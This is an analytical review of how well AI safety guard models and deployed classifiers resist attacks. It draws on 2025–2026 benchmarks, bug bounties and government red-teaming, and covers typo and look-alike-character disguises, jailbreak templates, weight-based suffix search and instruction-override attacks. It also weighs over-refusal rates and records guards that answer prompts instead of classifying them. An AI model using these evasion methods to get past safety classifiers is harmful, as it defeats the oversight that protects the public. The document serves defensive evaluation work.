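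Four comparisons from 2025 supply most of the evidence. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models on altered versions of harmful and harmless prompts. For the benchmark *Poly-Guard*, Mintong Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and attacked five of the strongest. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young compared ten guards on public prompts and newly written ones. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised tools with general language models. None of the four comparisons set the systems to the same false-positive rate, so differences in recall may partly come from different thresholds.

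### Recognising harm or recognising disguise

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, started with 100 plainly dangerous requests. They added typos to the keywords, disguised them with tricks such as look-alike characters, or replaced the whole request with a euphemism written by hand. They also put the requests inside 84 jailbreak templates collected from the internet. They applied nearly all of these changes to 100 harmless prompts as well, which shows whether a guard reacts to the harm or to the odd text.

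The table gives some of the results. For typos and disguised keywords, a request counts as missed if at least one of its five or six variants got past the guard.

| Guard | Plain harm missed | Missed with typos | Missed with disguised keywords | Euphemisms missed | Harmless prompts with look-alike characters flagged | Harmless prompts in jailbreak templates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
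| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 99% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 92% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 34% | 43% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 21% | 8% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 39% | 13% | 89% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 56% | 64% | 51% | 10% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 3% | 7% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99 of the 100 plain requests but missed a fifth of them once an attacker could choose among five kinds of typo. This weakness matters in practice because the model accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2025.

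Granite Guardian seems almost immune to these attacks, but it also flags many harmless prompts altered in the same ways. The 8B version flagged 92% of harmless prompts containing look-alike characters, and the 2B version flagged between 40% and 62% of those containing typos. As Bassani and Sanchez conclude, these guards seem to have learned that badly formed English is unsafe. Granite Guardian's results on euphemisms are more impressive, because euphemisms are ordinary English without odd spelling or characters. All four Granite Guardian models missed less than 10% of these, while every other model missed at least 21%.

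The jailbreak templates produced a similar pattern. Granite Guardian and MD-Judge, the only guards whose developers had reported training on attacks, caught at least 92% of the harmful requests even when an attacker could try all 84 templates on each one. Nearly all the other models missed every request in that test. But Granite Guardian and MD-Judge also flagged between 22% and 89% of harmless requests in the same templates. Some of these flags may be justified, because some templates may be objectionable whatever request they contain. Still, a guard that flags 89% of harmless requests in these templates has shown little ability to distinguish them from harmful ones.

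Commenters on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the study by Mariaccia and colleagues, disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that harmless users do not write jailbreaks, so blocking anything that looks like one does little harm. Another pointed out that people writing fiction do use convoluted prompts. The first argument is reasonable for templates copied from jailbreak forums, but it fails for typos, which anyone typing quickly or in a second language will make.

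### Attack text found by search

Training on known attacks gave Granite Guardian little protection against new ones tailored to it. Bassani and Sanchez used each guard's weights to search for a short suffix that would change its verdict. A one-token suffix evaded the guards 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, every guard missed at least 81% of the harmful requests. The Granite Guardian models missed at least 93%, even though IBM had trained them on suffixes from the same kind of search.

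An attacker with the weights can search for suffixes missing from that data. The result does not show that the whole system would fail, because Bassani and Sanchez did not check whether a guarded model would still answer the altered requests.

Kang and colleagues also used automated search, but started from attacks written to confuse a guard about its task. Some misled the guard about the categories of harm, some distracted it with an unrelated problem, and others tried to override its instructions. They tested five guards on harmful items that all five had flagged before the attack, so attack success in this study is the share of those items that got through.

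| Guard | Average attack success | Lowest and highest by domain |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 4% to 36% |
| A guard running on GPT-4o | 64.5% | 33% to 99% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 67.7% | 42% to 89% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% | 53% to 97% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67% to 100% |

WildGuard might have done best simply because it flags more of everything. The published scores make it possible to check this. Kang and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful item, so their plain test has equal numbers of both. On such a test, recall $R$ and the F1 score together determine the false-positive rate:

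$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - R - 1$$

In the finance domain, WildGuard's recall of 77.1% and F1 of 86.5% imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. Granite Guardian 5B had a recall of 74.3% and an implied false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Although the two guards had similar recall and false-positive rates on plain text, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against WildGuard and 84.2% of the time against Granite Guardian, a gap too large to be explained by a lower threshold in WildGuard.

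In other domains, WildGuard flagged harmless text much more often. By the same formula, its false-positive rate on private messages was about 39%, compared with 23% for Granite Guardian 5B. Its average advantage across domains is therefore harder to interpret than its advantage in finance.

WildGuard may have scored well because it was trained on disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. But IBM trained Granite Guardian on jailbreaks too, and the guards differ in base model and much else. Kang and colleagues also attacked only harmful items, so WildGuard could have scored well by flagging the attack text itself. The comparison also favours some guards unless the search adapted the attack text equally to each.

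Attacks also succeeded less often on items about practices that the European Union's AI Act bans outright than on less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. This was true for all the guards, and attacks involving the banned practices almost never succeeded against WildGuard. An average over many kinds of harm can therefore understate how well a guard resists attacks involving the most severe ones.

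### How much of the drop on new prompts is real

Young's study is best known for finding that guard models' accuracy fell steeply on unfamiliar prompts. It tested them on 1,300 public prompts from older collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations, and on 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful request as something respectable, such as academic research or a company's security test. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Young treats the size of this fall as a measure of how well a guard generalises.

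Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose because the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A guard that passed every harmless prompt and caught 20% of the harmful ones in each set would have an accuracy of 51% on the public set and 26% on the new one, even though it was equally good at recognising harm in both.

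The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The published accuracies and error-analysis counts fit the lower total if the study left out 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench.

The paper does not report recall separately for public and new prompts, but we can estimate it from the other figures. For Llama Guard 3 8B, 24.8% accuracy on 145 new prompts means 36 correct verdicts. This guard passed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall, so it probably passed all 10 harmless prompts in the new set. That leaves 26 correct verdicts on 135 harmful prompts, a recall of 19%. The same method gives 22% on the public prompts. The next table applies it to nine of the guards. These recall figures are new estimates that Young did not publish.

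| Guard | Reported fall in accuracy, in points | Estimated recall, public prompts | Estimated recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 84% | 37% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 49% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
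| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59% | 47% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 51% | 46% |

The 26-point fall for Llama Guard 3 8B almost disappears, because it caught a similarly low share of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's fall remains, and is slightly larger than reported. Even if it had wrongly flagged all ten harmless prompts, its recall on the new harmful ones would be only 36%. The estimates for the last two guards are less certain, because each flagged about a third of harmless prompts overall. If they flagged the same share here, their recall on the new harmful prompts would be two or three points higher than estimated.

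By this measure, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may still have done best on new prompts, but only at a false-positive rate that few companies would accept. Among the guards that flagged no more than 12% of harmless prompts, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored highest, at 43%. With 135 prompts, the margin of error is around eight points, so its lead over WildGuard could be due to chance.

### Contamination and other explanations

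Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's performance may have fallen so far because of contamination, the presence of test prompts or close copies in its training data. A contaminated guard can recognise a prompt from training without detecting what makes it harmful. Young acknowledges that a change in the prompts' style or difficulty could also explain the fall.

The new prompts are harder. Across all ten guards, 96.8% of verdicts on requests presented as corporate business were wrong, and no guard caught more than a quarter of these requests. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, between 9% and 28% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the category. A JailbreakBench request usually states its purpose, while someone posing as a security tester gives the guard a reason to let the request through. Even a guard that had never seen any of these prompts would probably do worse on requests with such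 a pretext.

Some of the new "harmful" prompts are also arguably harmless. One example asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and another comes from a bereaved customer seeking a late refund. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but they may have shared a definition of harm that no guard's policy includes. Questionable labels cannot explain the whole fall, though. Even if half of the 135 prompts were harmless and Qwen3Guard had passed all of those, its recall on the rest would be about 58%, still far below 91%.

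A newer benchmark gives stronger evidence against contamination as the main cause. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. At most 40% of their 1,100 plain harmful prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote or generated the rest. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Even if it caught every prompt from existing datasets, it must have caught at least 91% of the new ones.

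Qwen3Guard can therefore recognise harm in prompts it has never seen, as long as the harm is plain. It seems to struggle with Young's prompts mainly because of how they present the request. Unlike Young, Waibl and colleagues used the model's strict setting, which would raise its recall on borderline prompts, but their test excluded those.

Bassani and Sanchez looked for signs that guard models had memorised an attack that hides a request inside a series of nested stories. They changed the attack's wording but kept its logic. With an attacker choosing the best of five story settings, Granite Guardian 3 2B's miss rate rose from 0% to 98%, and the 8B version's rose from 0% to 29%. They concluded that these guards may have seen the original attack, or something like it, in training.

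The results for the other guards complicate this conclusion. The miss rate of Llama Guard 3 8B rose from 15% to 68%, a larger increase than for Granite Guardian 3 8B, although its developer had not reported any training on attacks. The new wording may therefore just have been more effective. The harmless prompts are better evidence of memorisation. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every harmless request that used the original wording, so it was evidently recognising the story and ignoring what the user wanted. The researchers did not test harmless requests with the new wording, so we don't know whether the guard would have flagged those too.

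A test can also favour a system without containing any of its training data. In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, more than any other system. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts. When the researchers had an unrelated model reword the 380 generated prompts, the small model's overall recall fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. A three-point fall across 1,100 prompts is about 33 prompts, or 9% of the reworded ones. The small model had apparently been responding to the other Mistral model's writing style. Guard developers who use one model to generate both training and test data risk the same error.

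A researcher could separate these explanations by writing new prompts in a plain style and rewording public ones without changing their difficulty. If a guard fails on both, it has probably memorised the originals. If it fails only when a respectable purpose hides the harm, it needs training on that kind of disguise, and keeping test prompts secret would not help.

### Why one guard ranks both best and worst

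Granite Guardian 5B had the smallest fall in Young's study, 6.5 points, and the highest attack success rate in Poly-Guard, 92.8%. Young recommends considering it for settings where new attacks are likely, but the Poly-Guard result is a reason to avoid it.

The two figures measure different things. A guard can show a small fall between two sets of prompts by doing badly on both. Granite Guardian 5B caught only about half of the public harmful prompts, so its detection rate had little room to fall. Flagging prompts at random with even odds would catch about half of each set and show no fall. Kang and colleagues counted only items that the guard had already caught, so their figure measures how easily an attack could reverse a correct verdict.

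Much of the guard's poor accuracy in Young's study also came from outputs that contained no verdict Young's software could read. Of its results on harmful prompts, 50.1% counted as errors. These included the 12.5% of prompts it wrongly passed and the 38% or so for which it gave no readable verdict. If a company blocked every prompt without a clear "safe" verdict, it would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts, but also about 34% of the harmless ones. If it let prompts without a readable verdict through, half of all harmful prompts would reach the guarded model.

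Some of the unreadable outputs were chatbot-style answers to the prompt instead of classifications. Granite Guardian 5B gave such answers in about 11% of cases, once writing a sample of fake news on request, and Nemotron Safety Guard 8B did so in about 14%. Young suggests that these guards revert to the behaviour of the assistant models they were built from. A guard that reverts this easily might also be unusually vulnerable to attacks that try to override its instructions, as many in Poly-Guard did, but neither study tested this.

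### Whether smaller guards are more robust

Young found smaller guards that outscored larger ones from the same family, as did Kang and colleagues. Young suggests that larger models may memorise benchmark patterns and therefore generalise less well. The table compares two pairs of guards. The first three rows come from Young's study and the last three from tests by Bassani and Sanchez.

| Measure | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B |
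|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.9% | 48.4% | 62.4% | 54.7% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 57.6% | 21.8% | 44.9% | 32.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 35.9% | 2.7% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Missed with typos | 44% | 20% | 56% | 48% |
| Missed with disguised keywords | 50% | 32% | 64% | 64% |
| Missed with a one-token suffix | 44% | 54% | 53% | 61% |

The smaller Llama Guard caught far more harmful prompts than the larger one, but it also flagged 13 times as many harmless prompts. It was more accurate overall because 65% of Young's prompts are harmful, so a guard that flags a lot is often right. A program that flagged every prompt would be 64.7% accurate, better than seven of the ten guards. The larger Llama Guard would be more accurate than the smaller one if harmless prompts made up more than about 52% of the test, as they do in almost any real traffic.

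The comparison settles little, as a rough calculation shows. If the larger Llama Guard also flagged a random 34% of the prompts it passes, its false-positive rate would rise to 35.9%, the same as the smaller model's, and its recall would rise to about 48%. Lowering its threshold should work better than flagging at random, so its recall at that false-positive rate could be well above 48%. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether it would exceed the smaller model's 57.6%.

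Poly-Guard provides even weaker support for the smaller Llama Guard. The smaller model's average F1 was 48.5%, above the larger model's 42.3% but below the 50% that a guard would score on that benchmark by flagging half of all items at random. By the formula given earlier, the smaller model's false-positive rate was within about four points of its recall in every domain, so it barely distinguished harmful items from harmless ones. In the messaging domain, it caught 44% of harmful items and flagged about 45% of harmless ones, while the larger model caught 49% and flagged about 12%.

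The ShieldGemma pair is a fairer test because both models flagged few harmless prompts. The 2B model flagged 29 of the 510 harmless prompts and the 9B model flagged 21, while the 2B model caught almost 13 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. Eight extra false positives are unlikely to explain that whole gap, though a small change in threshold can raise recall a lot when many scores are close to it.

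Even so, the estimates by type of prompt do not fit Young's explanation. If larger guards were relying on memorised benchmark prompts, their recall should have fallen more on new prompts than that of smaller guards, but it fell less in both the ShieldGemma and Llama Guard pairs. The smaller ShieldGemma had higher recall only on the public prompts, at about 49% compared with 34% for the larger one. On the new prompts the two were almost level, at 22% and 24%.

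For ShieldGemma, the wording of the instructions may matter more than the model's size. When Young ran ShieldGemma 2B with seven different instruction formats, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That spread of almost 21 points is much larger than the 8-point gap between the 2B and 9B models, but Young did not repeat the test with the 9B model. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard 8B varied by only one point across the same formats.

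The smaller ShieldGemma did not do better in other studies. The larger one had a higher F1 in every domain of Poly-Guard, but Kang and colleagues left the pair out of their size comparison because both models did so badly. The comparison therefore covered only Llama Guard and Granite Guardian 3B and 5B. The smaller Granite Guardian again had a slightly higher F1, but in the messaging domain it flagged about 48% of harmless items, compared with 23% for the larger one.

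Bassani and Sanchez's results fit the earlier evidence that size helps more against stored attacks than against an attacker who searches for new ones. The larger Llama Guard was much more robust to typos and disguised keywords, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts with the same changes. But it did worse than the smaller one against suffixes found by a search that used each guard's own weights. The larger guard also did worse against one-token suffixes in the ShieldGemma pair and in one of the two Granite Guardian pairs. With 100 prompts and only four pairs of guards, these results are supporting evidence at best.

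Waibl and colleagues used general language models to detect jailbreaks and found a pattern similar to a shift in threshold. In five of six pairs, the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, a Mistral model with 14 billion parameters caught 68.3% of attacks and flagged 9.7% of harmless prompts, while the version with 3 billion caught 74.4% and flagged 29.3%.

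### General language models and specialised tools

If size within a guard family settles little, a related question is whether specialised safety training is worth having at all. Mariaccia and colleagues asked six general language models to label prompts as harmful or harmless, using a very short instruction. They compared them with five specialised tools on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Their benchmark, BELLS, combines detection of jailbreaks, $D_J$, detection of plain harmful prompts, $D_P$, and the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts:

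$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_J + \tfrac{1}{4}D_P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{FPR})$$

Every general model scored higher than every specialised tool. The table here gives part of the ranking. The paper's table appears to swap the headings of its two detection columns, since its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests. The table here corrects the headings, which does not affect the scores.

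| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo, running on GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
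| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Mariaccia and colleagues call this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The ranking depends heavily on the plain prompts, though. NeMo, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard all caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect attacks, which partly explains their near-zero results on plain prompts. The researchers reply that a company needs protection from both kinds of misuse.

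The score also leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form, on which the specialised tools would have looked worse. Some flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to make the first set of labels, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones. The scores of Mistral Large, NeMo and Lakera Guard are uncertain enough that their order could be due to chance.

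These tests took place in January and February 2025, and newer guards have since caught up on plain prompts. In the 2026 benchmark, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of plain harmful prompts. OpenAI's open general model gpt-oss-120b, which has 15 times as many parameters, caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qwen3Guard took about a quarter of the time. Its safety training presumably made up for its smaller size.

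General models also did better on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues disguised 720 prompts, some of them harmless, with 13 techniques, and added other collections of attacks. The specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Both groups mostly missed requests drawn as pictures made of text characters, of which the median system caught 11.6%.

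The main objection to using a general model on every prompt is still the extra computation. Readers of the 2025 post pointed out that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles the computation, and that prompted models tend to flag requests whose risks are far-fetched. One reply suggested using a smaller model from the same company, which might add about 10%, but nobody had tested this.

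In their 2026 comparison, Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so they tested general models on jailbreaks against five dedicated attack detectors, but not against Qwen3Guard or Granite Guardian. The results therefore do not show that general models beat guard models on jailbreaks. Guards trained to judge harm might do much better than detectors trained to spot attacks. Testing the guards on the same disguised prompts, including the harmless ones, would show how much of the general models' advantage comes from their broader ability and how much from the detectors' narrow training.

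## Human red teaming and deployed classifiers

Anthropic has run several programmes to test how long a classifier can withstand people with a financial reason to get past it, which stored prompts cannot show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also attacked the safeguards of several companies. The best-defended systems now take experts hours to break instead of minutes, and Anthropic's systems refuse far fewer harmless requests than its first prototype did. Because these programmes changed so many things at once, they provide little evidence about which changes led to the improvements.

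### The bounty on Anthropic's prototype

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). The group included academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers estimated this from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, so the figure will be too high if people overstated their hours.

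Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced passing answers to all ten questions. The maximum reward was $15,000.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. The researchers also applied a stricter rule that required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's. By that rule, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant got passing answers to six across all of their reports.

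Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that the programme aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a strategy that works on some of the questions still reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a partial answer in the form of a simple model. Suppose that making a weapon takes $N$ steps and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the rate of their most successful participant. If a partial answer were worthless, the chance of getting through every step would be

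$$0.6^N$$

which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it probably flatters the defence. An attacker who gets six detailed answers could look for the other four in textbooks or ask a different chatbot.

However, the scores probably overstate how much dangerous help participants obtained. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or elicited very long answers that gained points through their length. The researchers concluded that participants had found it easier to exploit the grading than to get openly harmful requests past the classifiers.

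The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

This falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. For 4,720 hours, that is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours of combined effort. The programme is therefore good evidence against a universal jailbreak that turns up every few hundred hours, but not against one that takes a team several months. The rewards totalled $95,000, including about $3,000 for surveys, which is only about $20 per estimated hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with more incentive, particularly since rewards did not require more than half the detail.

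### What the prototype's robustness cost

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it as a product. Its strict thresholds also made attacks harder for a reason that has little to do with recognising harm. Rewording a harmful question to sound harmless works poorly against a classifier that also blocks many harmless questions.

The later chemical-weapons classifiers, which blocked over 95% of automated attacks, refused far less often. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. No single disguise in the test got answers to all ten questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks.

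The thousands of hours of human attacks and the 0.38-point rise in refusals come from different systems, though they are easy to cite as if they described one. Human attackers spent two months on the prototype. The 0.38-point rise was measured on the later system, which faced only attacks that software had assembled in advance.

The pairing and the 1.74% refusal rate of the improved version, which was trained on the same rules, both suggest that most of the prototype's refusals were unnecessary. Lowering a threshold adds some robustness but also increases false positives, while better training data can reduce both false positives and missed attacks.

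### A week open to the public

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out those who failed it.

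Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the method substantially for some others. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but not with one strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

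The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could retrain them and investigate people who repeatedly trigger them. Anthropic estimates that correcting the grader's mistakes would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

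The challenge does not establish that the public system was weaker than the prototype, even though nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the prototype. If attackers had found universal jailbreaks in the prototype at the rate seen in the challenge, one per 3,700 hours, they would have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The result also cannot show how much robustness Anthropic kept while making its classifiers less strict, because the company's account of the challenge includes no refusal rate.

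### Attacks on four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They had attackers test four successive systems, each of which refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. The attackers again tried to get answers to eight questions, and the researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

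| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Strategies that answered all eight questions | Attackers' own estimates of time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, at half detail | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, at half detail | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 33 hours on average for all five |
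| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail | 30 hours |

The first row shows what human attackers can do to a pair of classifiers with a tolerable refusal rate. They found four universal jailbreaks by the rule Anthropic had used for the prototype, against which attackers had found none. Looser thresholds may explain much of this difference, but the newer classifiers also came from smaller models, the rewards were larger, and attackers had two fewer questions to answer.

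The production system refused less traffic than the separate classifiers, and attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in it, in 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. The improvement in robustness may be real, but the counts are small. At the rate found against the separate classifiers, the same number of queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. There is even less evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade, since the cascade's rate would produce one or none almost half the time.

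Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest discovery took longer against the production system than against any other. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because 13 successful attacks will usually include a fast one, whereas the production system's shortest time came from its only successful attack.

The standard for a successful jailbreak also changed between systems. For the cascade, the researchers say only that no strategy answered every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would, which is harder to meet than a requirement of half the detail. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and substantial effort, so the people most able to break a system may not be the ones who sign up for a bounty.

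Dividing by the number of queries adjusts for unequal effort, but it makes a system look more robust when attackers try thousands of slight variations, which add many queries but few new ideas. The production system received about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that attackers used scripts.

### How long an expert needs

AISI's specialist testers pose as attackers, usually with the cooperation of the company whose system they are testing. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The forbidden information they obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

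Breaking safeguards now takes more effort, at least for the best-protected subjects. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier system and just over seven hours to break the later one, a roughly fortyfold increase. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the later system required a new attack. The increase therefore partly reflects whether the company had fixed a known weakness. Such fixes matter for security, but the comparison is less informative about how much harder it had become to discover a new weakness.

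According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

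These times are not comparable with the totals from Anthropic's programmes. The 1,736 hours spent on the production system include the work of everyone who found nothing, while the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work. AISI's seven hours are better compared with those 30, although AISI's testers may be more skilled than most bounty hunters and they tested different systems. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The expert's time is the more relevant figure for a company worried about a well-funded group, though a company worried about a curious amateur can take more reassurance from the total.

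Even the strongest deployed classifiers can fail against adaptive attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had changed what happens when a classifier flags a request. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of its June model, describes classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the user still gets an answer, a false positive does less harm than a refusal would, so Anthropic could set a lower threshold for flagging requests, and it did. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions ends up with the weaker model.

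Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers caught the tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. This implies that the classifiers have high recall on undisguised requests. For disguised requests, Anthropic concluded from internal and external red teaming that the cybersecurity safeguards are "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

The next version makes a similar trade between robustness and false positives. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses while it improves them. They cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity,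 but the strength of that finding depends on how thorough the search was, and a new model has had little time in public.

Claims about deployed systems are also hard to check. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes an argument over whether a well-known jailbreaker had beaten Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can persuade a model to drop its own refusal without a separate classifier missing anything. A screenshot of a rude or forbidden answer seldom shows whether the model or the classifier failed, or whether the classifier was meant to block that kind of answer.

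Companies also rely on tests of systems they no longer use. Anthropic supports its case for its deployed safeguards partly with large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers, alongside more recent tests of versions close to release. The earlier results are informative if each new classifier keeps the strengths of the last. But retraining can introduce weaknesses that nobody has tested for, and a design that uses less compute can miss attacks that a more compute-intensive one caught.

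### What human attackers reveal that stored tests miss

A stored test contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Cunningham and colleagues moved to the exchange classifier because attackers had found gaps between separate classifiers. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found a universal jailbreak that made the company rethink the design of its safeguards instead of just patching the gap. More examples of familiar attacks would probably not have exposed either problem.

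Human attackers also test the software around the classifier. In the prototype's bounty, they exposed the bug that delayed cutting off flagged answers. Cunningham and colleagues list reliable infrastructure among their main lessons because a deployment error can make a perfect classifier useless. Developers would not find such an error by running the classifier directly on a file of prompts.

The most useful thing these programmes measure is how much time and effort an attacker needs. Two classifiers might both have 99% recall on a stored test, yet someone might need an hour to find a reliable way past one and a month for the other. The time needed also determines which other defences can help. A company that takes a day to notice a suspicious account can't stop a 10-minute attack but could interrupt one that takes 30 hours of repeated blocked attempts. Anthropic's safeguards include other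 defences of this kind, such as monitoring public forums for new jailbreaks and a set of rapid responses.

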